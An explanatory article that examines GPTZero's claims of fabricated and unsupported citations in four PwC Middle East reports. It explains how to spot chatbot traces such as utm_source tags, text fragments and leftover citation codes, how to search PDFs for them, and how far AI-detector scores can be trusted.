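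The last of these stories is about a statistic on road accidents. In the GCC mobility report, PwC says three times in two pages that human error causes about 90% of them. Paul Esau of GPTZero told the Financial Times that PwC had used three different sources for this. According to TechSpot, PwC cited two studies and left the third statement without a source. The report itself doesn't quite match either account:

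| Where the figure appears | What PwC cites |
|---|---|
| Text on page 11 | The crash article with the wrong authors |
| Chart on page 12 | The German bus association's statement, as the source for the whole chart |
| Text on page 12 | A US Department of Transportation survey of crashes and a law firm's web page |

That makes four sources for three statements. Esau accepts that the figure is genuine. The government survey is the most promising of the four, because it is about the causes of crashes and its authors collected the data. But PwC dropped it from the revised report and cites only the crash article, with the correct authors. That article is about the crash of one driverless racing car, so at best it can repeat a statistic about human drivers from another source.

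The revision also shows that GPTZero's list is incomplete. The original report says that more than 90% of people in the Gulf states will live in urban areas by 2035. PwC has changed the year to 2050 but kept the same source, so one of the two versions must misstate that source.

### Why this check finds more than a search for fake sources

GPTZero highlighted only a few claims in each report, so its list can't show what share of PwC's claims are unsupported. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), a study of Wikipedia articles by the non-profit Wiki Education, gives a better idea of how common fabricated sources are compared with real sources that don't support the claim.

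The organisation ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT launched. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

Wiki Education expected to find many invented sources, but only 7% of the 178 articles, about 12, had any. More than two-thirds, at least 119, failed verification, which is Wiki Education's term for when an article has a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that doesn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed. An investigator who checked only whether the sources existed would have passed about 93% of the articles.

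The staff don't report checking any of the 2,900 articles that the detector didn't flag. Students misread sources too, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the failure rate is due to AI. The reviewers also knew that the software had flagged every article they read, which may have made them stricter. These problems matter less when comparing the two kinds of error, because the same people looked for both in the same articles, and a little extra strictness wouldn't explain the difference between 7% and two-thirds.

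The ratio may differ in PwC's reports, since consultants and student editors work differently and may use different tools, but the pattern is similar.

Wiki Education later made the check a condition for restoring text that its staff had removed. An instructor who knew the subject had to confirm that the information was accurate and find the specific facts in the cited sources. Many students swore that they had written the text themselves, but many instructors who tried to verify it came to agree with the staff that chatbots don't produce verifiable articles. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update published six months later, still described verifiability as a central concern. Wiki Education uses the detector to decide which text needs a closer look, and doesn't treat a flag as proof that a machine wrote it.

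## Reading a web address for traces of a chatbot

Reference 4 in the eMobility security report links to a real article whose title fits the sentence that cites it. GPTZero singled out the reference because its web address contains a chatbot's name. Addresses, titles and stray codes can contain traces of the software an author used. Finding these traces takes only a few minutes, but it is easy to read too much into them.

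### What comes after the question mark

A web address begins with the name of a site and the location of a page on it. A question mark after that introduces parameters, which give the site extra information. Most parameters have a name, an equals sign and a value, and ampersands (&) separate them.

Some parameters are needed for a link to work. Reference 16 in the eMobility security report links to a press release from IDC, a market research company, and the address includes `containerId=prMETA51977024`. That parameter appears to identify the press release, so removing it would probably break the link.

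Tracking parameters, by contrast, show a site's owner where visitors come from without changing the page they see. The most common are UTM tags, named after the Urchin Tracking Module, part of the software that became Google Analytics. Of the five tags, `utm_source` is the most important because it identifies the site that sent the visitor. The others record the type of link, the marketing campaign, the search terms and which of several links the visitor clicked. A shop might add `utm_source=newsletter` to the links in its newsletter to count the customers who arrive from it.

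OpenAI uses the same system. According to *Publishers and Developers*, its help page for website owners, ChatGPT automatically adds `utm_source=chatgpt.com` to referral links so that owners can measure their traffic from ChatGPT search. OpenAI didn't design the tag to label AI-written text, but anyone who copies the link into a report copies the tag too, unless they delete it.

### Which links get a tag

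ChatGPT doesn't tag every link. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found in *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* (2024, updated June 2026) that ChatGPT usually tags the links it gives as sources for a statement. In tests from June 2025, it tended to leave out the tag when the user had asked for a particular site's address, when the topic was medical, legal or financial, or when the link led to a login page. Seer calls this a reconstruction of ChatGPT's behaviour at one moment, and its account of the reasons is partly guesswork.

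Until June 2025, ChatGPT also left the tag off the additional links it listed under "More". Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, noticed the change, which PPC Land dates to 13 June. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) quotes a post in which Gabe gave the new tag as `utm_source=chatgpt`, without ".com". That may be shorthand, but searching for the shorter form is safest because it finds both.

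Other chatbots leave different traces. The table combines Seer's findings with those in *Signs of AI writing*, a guide that Wikipedia's editors compiled from text people had pasted into articles.

| Chatbot | What it may add to a link |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | `utm_source=chatgpt.com` or `utm_source=openai` |
| Microsoft Copilot | `utm_source=copilot.com` |
| Grok | `referrer=grok.com` |
| Gemini and Claude | Usually nothing |
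| Perplexity | Nothing, according to Seer |

Site owners can often still recognise visitors from Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, because the browser separately reports which site they came from. That information isn't in the address, so it can't end up in a reference list.

### The address in reference 4

PwC gives the title of the article as "Cybersecurity threats escalate in the energy sector", the publisher as Energy Monitor and the date as 17 February 2021. The address has these parts:

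| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| `www.energymonitor.ai` | Energy Monitor's website |
| `/digitalisation/` | A section of the site |
| `cybersecurity-threats-escalate-in-the-energy-sector/` | The article |
| `?` | The start of the parameters |
| `utm_source=chatgpt.com` | The tag that ChatGPT adds |
| `&` | A separator |
| `cf-view` | A second parameter, without a value |

The site is therefore Energy Monitor, and ChatGPT appears only in the tag. The ".ai" is the country code of Anguilla, and sites all over the world use it, so it is not a trace of a chatbot.

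The address ends in `cf-view`, although The Next Web wrote that it "literally ended in 'chatgpt.com'" and repeated the claim in a subheading. Further down, the same article correctly calls `utm_source=chatgpt.com` a tag, and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* correctly describes it as a parameter in the address. The mistake matters a little, because readers who see only the first claim could think that PwC had cited a conversation with ChatGPT as its source.

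It isn't clear where `cf-view` came from. It isn't on OpenAI's help page, so Energy Monitor's site or some other software probably added it. An investigator could open the article at its plain address and see whether `cf-view` appears. If the site adds it when the page loads, somebody at PwC probably opened the article and copied the address from the browser instead of pasting a link from ChatGPT's answer. That would be slightly to PwC's credit, though it wouldn't show that anyone read the article.

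PwC cites the article for the statement that cyberattacks on energy systems are an increasing global threat. The footnote number for reference 4 appears directly after the words "global threat", although GPTZero lists it as missing among PwC's human errors. Reference 5, which GPTZero also says is missing, is at the bottom of another page, where PwC explains why the report leaves out hydrogen cars.

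The only reference with a ChatGPT tag looks like one of the better ones in the report, and the reference to the invented article about air quality in Riyadh has no tag.

### What the tag proves

PwC's link very probably passed through ChatGPT. Wikipedia's editors consider the tag near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, with rare exceptions. For example, Google has occasionally listed tagged addresses in its search results, so someone who clicks on one can copy the tag without having used ChatGPT.

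Tagged links can also spread between documents. Anyone who clicks on PwC's reference and copies the address from their browser may put a ChatGPT tag in their own report. Energy Monitor's statistics may also count them as a visitor from ChatGPT, even though they came from PwC. PwC's writers could have picked up the tag this way, but the simpler explanation is that one of them got the link from ChatGPT.

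The tag doesn't show how that person used ChatGPT. They may have asked it to write the passage and kept its sources, written the passage themselves and then asked for something to cite, or used it as a search engine and read the article carefully. *Signs of AI writing* similarly warns that the tag alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the text, because some Wikipedia editors use AI tools to find sources for existing passages.

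GPTZero goes further, writing that the tag indicates that the address "was generated by ChatGPT". The article dates from February 2021, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so ChatGPT linked to an existing page and added a tag to the address. A reader could easily take "generated" to mean that ChatGPT had made the source up.

The tag gives a rough date. According to Seer, OpenAI released ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. If the link came from that feature, somebody added reference 4 in that month or later, which helps a little in dating a report whose publication date is uncertain. PwC published the agentic AI report in the same month that the feature came out, so that report is unlikely to contain such tags.

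The format of reference 4 may be a further clue. Only references 4, 14 and 15 follow American Psychological Association style, with initials after each surname, an ampersand before the last author and a full stop after the date. The other 15 entries are bare addresses or use looser formats. Reference 14 is the invented Riyadh article, and reference 15 is the Brighente paper with the wrong journal. Reference 4 lists N. Ferris as both the first and the third author. All three may have come from the same chatbot, or from one colleague who prefers that style. Reference software also produces it, so the format only suggests a common origin.

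### Why a missing tag proves nothing

The link in reference 4 should still work if everything from the question mark onwards is deleted. Careful writers and copy-editors often make this cut to shorten addresses, without meaning to hide anything. *ChatGPT Remove UTM Source from links (clean URLs)* (ezzdev, 2025) is a small script that strips the tag from every link in ChatGPT. Its page shows only three installs, so the script can't account for many missing tags, but it shows how easy they are to remove.

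Many chatbot links never had a tag, including most links from Claude and Gemini and the links that ChatGPT listed under "More" before June 2025, so a report without tags could still have come entirely from a chatbot. Tags are also most likely to remain in documents that nobody cleaned up, which makes them better evidence of careless ChatGPT use than of heavy use.

### Text fragments

The addresses in references 12 and 16 of the eMobility security report contain a different kind of trace, a text fragment, which is `#:~:text=` followed by some words. web.dev's *Boldly link where no one has linked before* explains that the browser looks for those words on the page, scrolls to them and highlights them. Addresses can't contain spaces, so each space appears as `%20`. For a long passage, the fragment includes only the opening and closing words, separated by a comma.

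Several kinds of software create text fragments:

- **Google's search results.** When Google quotes a short answer from a web page above its results, the link to the page has a text fragment. Google was already doing this in June 2020, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Wont Add Featured Snippet Highlight Tracking To Search Console* (2020), more than two years before ChatGPT launched.
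- **Google's AI Overviews.** These are AI-written summaries that appear with the search results. Google often adds text fragments to their links, but Search Engine World's *How to Track Traffic from AI Overviews and Featured Snippets in GA4* warns that other search features use the same pattern, which makes them hard to tell apart.
- **Browsers.** A reader can select a passage and copy a link to it. TidBITS's *Text Fragments Enable Deep Linking on Web Pages* (2025) gives the name of the command as Copy Link with Highlight in Safari and Copy Link to Highlight in most browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Chrome. Firefox users can install an extension.

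A chatbot could add text fragments too, although OpenAI's help page mentions only the `utm_source` tag. A text fragment is poor evidence of AI use because it could just as easily come from an ordinary Google search, or from a careful researcher who wanted to show readers the exact passage. Web Platform DX's *Scroll to text fragment* puts their use at about 0.078% of page loads, or roughly one in 1,300, which is a very large number across the whole web.

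Text fragments are more useful for checking whether a source supports a claim, because they show which passage the link was meant to highlight. Reference 12 is one of PwC's sources for the claim that around 60% of American electric car owners worry about cybersecurity. The fragment in its link marks a passage in The Hindu that begins "An attack on an EV's" and ends "ripple effect of security vulnerabilities". That sounds like an explanation of how an attack spreads rather than a survey result, which fits GPTZero's finding that the article doesn't contain the figure. Whoever made the link was probably looking at a passage about something else, or the link originally belonged to a different sentence.

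The fragment in reference 16 fits its claim better. PwC said cybersecurity spending "in the region" would grow by over 10% to $6.2 billion in 2024. The fragment marks what seems to be the opening sentence of IDC's press release, which starts with "Johannesburg – Spending on security products". The release's title also mentions double-digit growth, but it refers to the Middle East and Africa together, while PwC's report is about the Gulf and mentions Middle Eastern consumers in the next paragraph. If the $6.2 billion covers both the Middle East and Africa, readers of PwC's report will probably think the Middle East spends more than it does.

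To see the highlighted passage, an investigator can remove any line breaks and spaces the PDF added to the address, then paste it in full into a recent browser. If no text is highlighted, the page may have changed since the link was made.

Reference 13 cites the same article in The Hindu without a text fragment. Somebody may have removed the fragment, or the two references may have come from different searches.

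### Titles with a vertical bar

GPTZero also found that many references in the agentic AI report use the title from a web page's code, and counts this as an indicator of language model use. This title, which browsers show on the tab, is usually separate from the headline on the page. Websites often add their own name to it after a vertical bar, as in PwC's reference 1, "Agentic AI: A deep dive into the future of automation | VentureBeat".

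This is the weakest of the traces. Software that collects pages for a chatbot may well take the title from the page's code, but bookmarks and many reference managers take it from there too. A person can also copy it from search results, which often display it. GPTZero accepts that a reference manager could have caused other oddities in the PwC reports, such as repeated details within an entry.

The titles are still useful for working out how somebody made a reference. Software that reads a title from a page's code normally stores it with that page's address. In reference 5 of the agentic AI report, the title belongs to one article and the link leads to another, so software probably didn't just copy both from the same page. A person or a language model probably combined them.

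### Leftover citation codes

When ChatGPT cites a web page, its answer contains a short code that the chat window turns into a link. Sometimes the code survives when a user copies the answer into another document. It typically looks like `turn0search0`, and the last number rises as the answer goes on. Invisible characters often surround the code, and the word "cite" may come directly before it. Wikipedia's editors first noticed the code in February 2025. The Decoder's *Here’s how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* repeats that date.

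| Text to look for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| `turn0search`, `turn0news`, `turn0image`, `turn1file` | ChatGPT |
| `oaicite`, `oai_citation`, `contentReference` | ChatGPT, because of a bug |
| `attributableIndex` | ChatGPT |
| `attached_file:1` or `web:1`, in square brackets | Possibly Perplexity, since autumn 2025 |
| `grok-card` | Grok |

A subtler trace is a website's name followed by a plus sign and a number. Wikipedia gives the example of an article on a computer security standard, where "ISO+3" appears twice in a row in the body text. Chatbots also leave blanks for the user to fill in, such as "2025-XX-XX" for a date or "INSERT_SOURCE_URL" for an address.

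These codes are stronger evidence than a tagged link. A link can come from a search, but codes like `turn0search0` appear at the end of sentences, so somebody almost certainly pasted in part of a chatbot's answer. The chatbot may not have written the sentence, though, because people sometimes give chatbots their own text and ask for sources or corrections. The codes also aren't evidence about the document's other pages. GPTZero doesn't report any such codes in the four PwC reports.

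### How to search a PDF

The simplest method is to search the PDF for short terms. A long address usually runs over several lines, and the program may not recognise it as one piece of text. In PwC's reference 4, the address breaks in the middle of the article's name, so a search for "chatgpt" could find it even if a search for the whole address fails. Good terms to start with are `utm_`, `chatgpt`, `openai`, `copilot`, `grok`, `:~:text`, `oaicite`, `oai_` and `turn0`. If the PDF is a scan, the investigator has to run text recognition on it first.

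An ordinary search covers only the text on the page. A PDF can also contain clickable links, whose addresses are stored separately and may differ from the printed ones. An author might tidy the printed address and leave the tag in the link, or link a phrase such as "read more" without printing an address at all. Holding the mouse over a link usually shows where it leads, but this is slow in a long report. The free Poppler tools can list the addresses and extract the printed text:

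```
pdfinfo -url report.pdf
pdftotext report.pdf report.txt
```

In recent versions of Poppler, the first command lists the clickable links. The second saves the printed text in a file that is easy to search.

The eMobility security report shows why it is worth checking both the printed references and the embedded links. The ChatGPT tag is in the printed reference and appears twice among the embedded links, probably because the address runs over two lines, each with its own link. The text fragments in the addresses for The Hindu and IDC appear only in the printed references. The embedded links end before the fragments, so an investigator who checked only the links would have missed them.

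It is best to save a copy of the original file before telling anyone about a finding. Removing a tag takes seconds, and a corrected PDF may replace the old one at the same address.

### How to search a whole website

Entering `site:pwc.com "utm_source=chatgpt.com"` in Google searches PwC's site for the tag, and adding `filetype:pdf` limits the results to PDFs. This is quick but unreliable, and finding nothing is very weak evidence that the tag is absent. Search engines often ignore punctuation and don't index every page. They also mainly search the text that readers can see, so they may miss a tag hidden behind a link.

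A more thorough way is to download the pages and PDFs, where the site's rules allow it, and search the files directly. For web pages, the investigator needs to search the page's code, which contains the full address of every link. PDFs usually store their contents in compressed form, so a direct search of the files can miss text that is plainly visible on the page. Extracting the text and links first, as above, avoids this. A single command can then look for the main traces in a whole folder:

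```
grep -rniE "utm_source=(chatgpt|openai|copilot)|referrer=grok|oaicite|oai_citation|turn[0-9]+(search|news|file|image)" folder
```

Someone then has to read every result. Some will be pages about the traces, such as marketing advice on counting visitors from ChatGPT. Others may come from readers' comments, which aren't evidence of how the site's own staff work. The person checking should also record which page or reference contains the trace, since a tag in one footnote is no reason to suspect the site's other footnotes.

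### How often these traces appear

No one seems to have published a count of ChatGPT's link tags in research papers or official documents. The nearest figures are for leftover chatbot phrases. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reports that a Google Scholar search for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of older versions of ChatGPT, found 115 results. Some of those may be papers about chatbots that quote the phrase, so probably fewer than 115 include it by accident.

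infoDOCKET's *As of my last knowledge update* (2025) summarises a study that looked for similar signs in leading journals. The study found articles with signs of ChatGPT text whose authors hadn't declared using it, mostly in medicine and computer science, and other researchers were already citing many of them. These papers had passed through editors and, in most cases, peer reviewers, who missed whole sentences addressed to a chatbot's user. A tag in the middle of a long web address is much easier to overlook.

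Without a count of link tags, no one can tell whether one tag among the eMobility security report's 18 references is unusual. The count would also need to show how often tagged references turn out to be wrong. If most of them are sound, as PwC's reference 4 appears to be, the tag would be a poor way to choose which references to check first.

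## Deciding whether a person or a machine made the errors

The checks so far show what is wrong with a reference, and sometimes which software it passed through, but not whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Readers who only want to know whether to trust a claim don't need to know this, because an invented source can't support the claim either way. But it affects who deserves the blame and helps predict what else is wrong. A typing slip usually affects only one reference, while an invented article probably came from a chatbot's answer, and the report may contain other parts of that answer.

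### GPTZero's sorting rule

GPTZero sorts errors by how they usually arise. It attributes misspellings, numbering mistakes, incomplete web addresses and other probable typing or copying slips to a person. It attributes invented or blended titles and authors, the errors that make a vibe citation, to a machine. Repeated details within one reference are ambiguous because a citation manager (software that stores references and formats them automatically) can also cause them.

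The table applies the rule to some of GPTZero's own examples. The last column is a guess in every row.

| Error | Report | GPTZero's verdict | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same heading and paragraph on pages 4 and 10 | Transforming Governance | Human | Somebody pasted the text twice |
| Three of the ten threats in a table have identical text as "description" and "example" | eMobility security report | Human | Somebody filled an empty cell by copying the one beside it |
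| A title that begins "Hat percentage of car crashes" | GCC mobility report | Human | Somebody copied the title and missed the "W" |
| Publisher named as both author and publisher | Transforming Governance | Ambiguous | A citation manager or a language model |
| Cyberattack on Mumbai's power grid dated 2021 instead of 2020 | eMobility security report | Ambiguous | A date from a later news story, or a model's mistake |

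It makes sense to class some errors as human. A language model predicts likely text, so it seldom drops the first letter of a title, but a person selecting text with a mouse can miss it. The rule identifies who made an error, though, not necessarily who wrote the text. For example, somebody pasted the same paragraph into Transforming Governance twice, but a chatbot may have written it.

PwC cites a statement by the German bus association for its chart of megatrends, and the entry shows the limits of the rule. It gives the publisher as "MBI", but the link leads to the German interior ministry, the BMI. A closing quotation mark also splits the date, leaving "21." inside the title and "March 2023" outside it. Both look like a person's slips, so somebody probably typed or edited the entry by hand. The reference is still one of the worst in the report, because the statement doesn't support the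 chart.

GPTZero's post has no figures for how often people and models make each kind of error, so deciding which of them made the errors in a single entry takes judgement. The decision is easier when a report has many errors. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes an earlier GPTZero investigation in which only five of the 45 citations accurately reflected real sources, and mistyping is unlikely to explain the other 40. In the PwC reports, four of the 104 entries met GPTZero's definition of fake, so the case for each one has to be made separately.

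Paul Esau of GPTZero has suggested another test, which is whether a report cites different sources for the same fact. PwC's GCC mobility report does this each time it says that human error causes about 90% of road accidents, and eWeek quotes him as saying that "no human is going to cite the same fact three times in two ..." in this way. One careful author probably wouldn't, but several authors easily could if each wrote a part of the report and found their own source. The report lists seven contacts from PwC's offices in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India and from its partner Earthna. They may not all have written parts of it, but the list makes combined human drafts about as plausible an explanation as a chatbot.

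### The footnotes in Transforming Governance

The reference list in PwC's Transforming Governance has 17 entries, but only the first ten have numbers. Notes 7 to 10 appear on page 7, and notes 1 to 6 follow on page 8. Numbers 5 and 6 each appear twice, and both 5s are in the same sentence about Colombia.

By GPTZero's rule, these are human errors. The ten numbers are out of order, but each leads to the correct entry, and they would run from 1 to 10 if pages 7 and 8 were swapped. Somebody probably numbered the notes and then moved a page. A language model that wrote the report from beginning to end would be more likely to start at 1.

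GPTZero counts 12 footnote numbers on the two pages, but the text stored in the PDF has 14. The extra two are a second 4 in the paragraph about Singapore and an 8 in the middle of "Social Security Administration". Entry 8 is a United Nations survey of online government, so a citation to it doesn't belong inside the name of an American agency. Most of the other numbers seem to be separate items placed over a gap in the sentence, while the extra two come directly after a word. They may be left over from an earlier draft with different numbering, which would again point to a person editing.

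The seven unnumbered entries are more suspicious than any of this. GPTZero marked all seven "fake" or "unsure", compared with only one of the ten numbered entries. The unnumbered entries also lack the colon that follows "Retrieved from" in every numbered entry.

The list therefore probably has two origins. Somebody may have asked a chatbot for sources on the subject and pasted the answer under the existing references. The seven unnumbered entries could also come from another document's bibliography, or from a colleague with different habits. Comparing them with the ten numbered entries is a little unfair, because six of those are home pages, which have few details to get wrong. Still, an investigator with time to check only part of the list should start with the seven unnumbered entries. GPTZero's rule wouldn't flag them, since it treats a missing number as an ordinary human error.

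### Checking GPTZero's list of errors

GPTZero reported some human errors in the eMobility security report that aren't there. It lists the small footnote number 4 and note 5 as missing, but both are in the copy of PwC's report that was online in February 2026. Note 5 is a remark, not a source, so PwC had a reason to leave it out of the list at the end. Numbering remarks and sources in one sequence is confusing, though, and anyone who looked only at the list would see it jump from 4 to 6.

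GPTZero seems more likely to have overlooked the superscript 4 in the eMobility security report than to have read a version without it. It quotes references 4, 11, 12 and 17 from the report, and all four match the February copy. Such a version is still possible, because PwC does replace its files. Its August 2026 revision of the GCC mobility report has different references and numbers from that report's February copy.

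The same goes for the missing "W". GPTZero places it in reference 17 of the GCC mobility report, but in the February copy it is in reference 19, and reference 17 is an article from a website about electric cars. The other reference numbers GPTZero gives for that report match the February copy. The August revision no longer includes the entry with the error.

GPTZero's post has other slips, such as "New South Whales" for New South Wales. By GPTZero's own rule, that misspelling is a sign of a human writer.

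Anyone can confirm the verdicts on the Riyadh article and the crash article from the journals, so none of this affects them. It matters more for the claim that the reports contain too many errors for anyone to have checked them, because every mistaken example inflates the error count. GPTZero's investigators plainly did check their own work, and they still missed a few errors.

Anyone making such a list should look at the page as well as the extracted text, and search the whole document before calling a note missing. The list should also identify the document's version. The `pdfinfo` command from the previous check shows a PDF's creation and last-modified dates, if the file contains them. It also helps to have a second person look up every error using only the list. Someone doing that for GPTZero would have found the small 4 in a minute or two.

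### What an AI detector measures

Most AI detectors are classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Their developers collect texts that people wrote and texts that language models generated. The program converts each text into numbers and adjusts its internal settings until it separates the two groups as well as it can. It then runs the same calculation on a new text and gives a score for each category.

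Some detectors use a simpler clue, which is how predictable each word is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words more often than people do. Other detectors look for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer builds into a chatbot's choice of words.

A classifier can learn only from its training examples. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that these examples usually cover only part of what language models produce, mainly answers to common, direct requests. A consultant who writes a draft and asks a chatbot to polish it, or to translate it from Arabic, produces a different kind of text. People don't agree on whether such a text counts as AI-generated.

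A detector that responds to predictable wording could also mistake a consulting firm's marketing prose for a machine's. GPTZero lists phrases from Transforming Governance that it considers typical of AI, such as "dynamic mechanism" and "data-driven framework", and says the report never defines its subject, but consulting firms wrote like this long before ChatGPT.

An investigator could easily check whether the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing by running it on reports that PwC Middle East published before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If it flags many of them, a high score for a newer report is weak evidence that AI wrote it. Wiki Education's study included a check like this, and Pangram flagged no articles from before the launch. GPTZero doesn't mention running one on PwC's reports.

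### What 84% means

GPTZero's 84% is the probability that Transforming Governance is entirely AI-generated, not the share of its words that a machine wrote.

GPTZero's 84% is the probability that the report was entirely AI-generated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* omits "entirely" and gives the figure as the probability of "being AI-generated". GPTZero has a separate "Mixed" category for texts that are partly AI-generated, so the remaining 16% includes the chance that a person and a machine both contributed. If the software is right, the chance that AI wrote at least some of the report is higher than 84%.

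GPTZero words its result for page 8 differently, calling the page "100% AI-written". It is unclear from the post whether that is a probability or a share of the text. Either way, 100% must be rounded, because no classifier's result can be certain.

A probability like this also depends on how common AI-written documents are. Suppose the developers set up the detector with a collection of texts, half of which were entirely AI-generated. A score of 84% then means the wording is about five times as likely to appear in the AI-generated texts as in the others (0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25). If only one in ten consulting reports is entirely AI-generated, the odds that a given report is AI-generated are 1 to 9 before considering its wording. Multiplying by 5.25 gives odds of about 0.58 to 1, or a probability of about 37%.

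The same calculation can also give a probability higher than 84%. If the two fake references have already led a reader to think there is a 75% chance that a machine wrote the whole report, the starting odds are 3 to 1, and the same score raises the probability to 94%. These numbers are only illustrations, because GPTZero doesn't state in its post what mix of texts its figure assumes. But 84% shouldn't settle the question, since the result depends on how likely the reader thought machine authorship was before seeing the score.

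The score rises to 100% if the detector ignores the endmatter (the references and other material at the back). Excluding it makes sense because, as Las Vergnas (2026) notes in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the developers of Pangram, a rival detector, say their tool isn't designed for reference sections. They also warn about errors in text extracted from PDFs. Transforming Governance is prone to these errors. Its footnote numbers get separated from their sentences, and its bullet points turn into unreadable characters.

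An investigator should decide which parts of a document to leave out before seeing any scores, because trying several versions and reporting the highest score makes the document look more suspicious than it is. GPTZero at least gives both figures.

### How far to trust the score

Research on AI detectors supports two different conclusions. Geng and Poibeau are sceptical and say people should treat detector scores as a reference, not as decisive evidence. They cite a 2023 test by Rashidi and colleagues, in which a detector wrongly flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts, and other studies that found detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. That bias could matter for a firm with offices in 12 countries in the Middle East.

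Most of these error figures come from 2023 and 2024, and detectors seem to have improved since. Las Vergnas, who criticizes the use of detectors, accepts that Jabarian and Imas found high accuracy for Pangram in 2025. Neither set of results gives an error rate for the software that GPTZero ran on PwC's reports in July 2026.

Performance also depends on which model wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau describe a test in which the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of at least 88% on text from several models, but only about 55% on text from Claude. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Detectors also tend to recognise the output of older and smaller models more easily, and their accuracy falls as people edit the text more heavily.

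These last weaknesses mostly cause a detector to miss AI text, so they are a reason to distrust a low score but don't explain a high one. For example, a report that a chatbot drafted and three consultants then rewrote might pass as human-written. For Transforming Governance, the concern is a false alarm, so the relevant figures are those on genuine abstracts and second-language writers.

Short passages are harder to judge than long ones, according to Geng and Poibeau, and page 8 of Transforming Governance, which contains the claims about Denmark and the other countries, has only about 400 words. The surrounding text can also affect the result. In a few trials with Pangram, Las Vergnas found that the label on an unchanged sentence could differ between versions of a text. This is a reason not to rely on a score for page 8 alone, since it might change if the investigator submitted page 7 as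 well. Las Vergnas doesn't present the trials as a measure of how often detectors are wrong.

Las Vergnas's main objection would apply even to a perfect detector. Two researchers could each ask a chatbot to write up an argument and get exactly the same words. One might have accepted the chatbot's argument without thinking about it, while the other developed it over a long discussion and tested every step. No program could distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

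A consultant could have a chatbot write an entire report and then open every source. The report would contain no fake references, but its AI-detection score would still be close to 100%. The scores for the PwC reports therefore can't show whether anyone checked the sources. They also can't show whether Denmark uses Citizen Pulse, which matters more to a reader than who wrote the claim.

The detector is most useful for choosing which documents or pages to check first. Even some companies that sell detectors advise caution. Las Vergnas cites a warning from Turnitin, whose software many universities use, that its AI report shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student.

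### Do fake citations, unsupported claims and high scores go together?

GPTZero writes that its findings "once again reveal a correlation" between hallucinated citations, high detector scores and fabricated claims. The Decoder repeats part of this in *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*, writing that the reports with the highest AI scores also had the most false sources. If the correlation is real, finding any one of these signs is a reason to look for the other two.

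The four PwC reports are not enough to establish a correlation between bad references and being flagged by the detector. GPTZero's automated search picked these reports because their references looked suspect, so there are none with sound references to compare them with. We would also need to know how often the detector flags reports with sound references.

Suppose an AI detector labels 60% of all recent consulting reports "AI-generated" or "Mixed". Four reports chosen at random would then all get one of those labels 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the share were 80%, this would happen 41% of the time. Nobody has published the real share for PwC Middle East, but it could be high because so many companies use AI for routine writing.

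Comparing the numbers within the group doesn't help much either. Transforming Governance has the most fake entries, but only one more than the GCC mobility report. GPTZero decided in advance to highlight exactly three unsupported claims in each of the other reports, so that count can't vary with the detector's score.

GPTZero's work on academic papers is a slightly better test. The company told Fortune (2026) that around half of the papers with hallucinated citations from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. That figure doesn't cover papers with sound references. If the detector flagged a tenth of those, the link between hallucinated citations and AI-written text would be strong, but if it flagged half, there would be no link.

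The other half of those papers had invented references in text that didn't look especially machine-written. This would happen if researchers wrote their own papers and used a chatbot only for the bibliography, or if they heavily edited text the chatbot had written. A low score therefore doesn't show that the references are real.

In Wiki Education's study of articles that a detector had flagged, far more had unsupported claims than invented sources. A high detector score may therefore be a fairly good reason to look for unsupported claims but a poor reason to expect invented sources.

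A proper test would take a random sample of reports, have one group check the references and claims without seeing any detector scores, and have someone else run the detector. Until someone does this, the correlation is a reasonable guess. It fits the way chatbots work, but it comes from a company that sells both a detector and a citation checker.

According to Fortune, GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, also argued that checking citations is a different kind of problem from detecting AI text, because it tests facts that anyone can verify. He was defending the citation checker against detectors' bad reputation, and he is right about the difference. That difference is also a good reason not to add a detector's score to a case that the references already prove.

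### Whether AI is the real problem

The Decoder ends its summary of the PwC findings by saying that whether this is really an AI problem is "a separate question". It adds only that the same thing happens in academia. It also describes vibe citing as loose referencing that doesn't support the claims, which is broader than GPTZero's definition and covers a lot of ordinary bad scholarship.

There is some reason to doubt that a chatbot made the errors in the four reports, since most are unsupported claims or copying mistakes, which people also make on their own.

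GPTZero argues that the density of errors, human and machine alike, strongly suggests that nobody fully vetted the reports before publication, and that it points to a lack of oversight and a reliance on AI-generated text. The density is convincing evidence that nobody fully vetted the reports, but it doesn't show that they relied on AI, since a report that people wrote badly and nobody read would also be full of errors. Evidence of AI has to come from errors that people rarely make, such as the Riyadh article.

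The best evidence that nobody checked comes from mistakes that need no research to find. In the GCC mobility report, a sentence about a digital platform in Abu Dhabi ends "under which around 69 AVs are being currently", with the verb missing. On another page, petrol taxis "deliver the lowest across both" types of service, with no noun after "lowest". A language model would be unlikely to leave out these words. A person probably deleted them while editing, and then nobody read the result.

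AI use and poor checking can together explain a fabricated citation. An author who writes from sources has to open them at some point, and will notice if one doesn't exist. A chatbot supplies the sentence and the reference together, so the author can skip that step. A reviewer is then the only person who might catch the error, so the same lack of checking does more damage than it did before.

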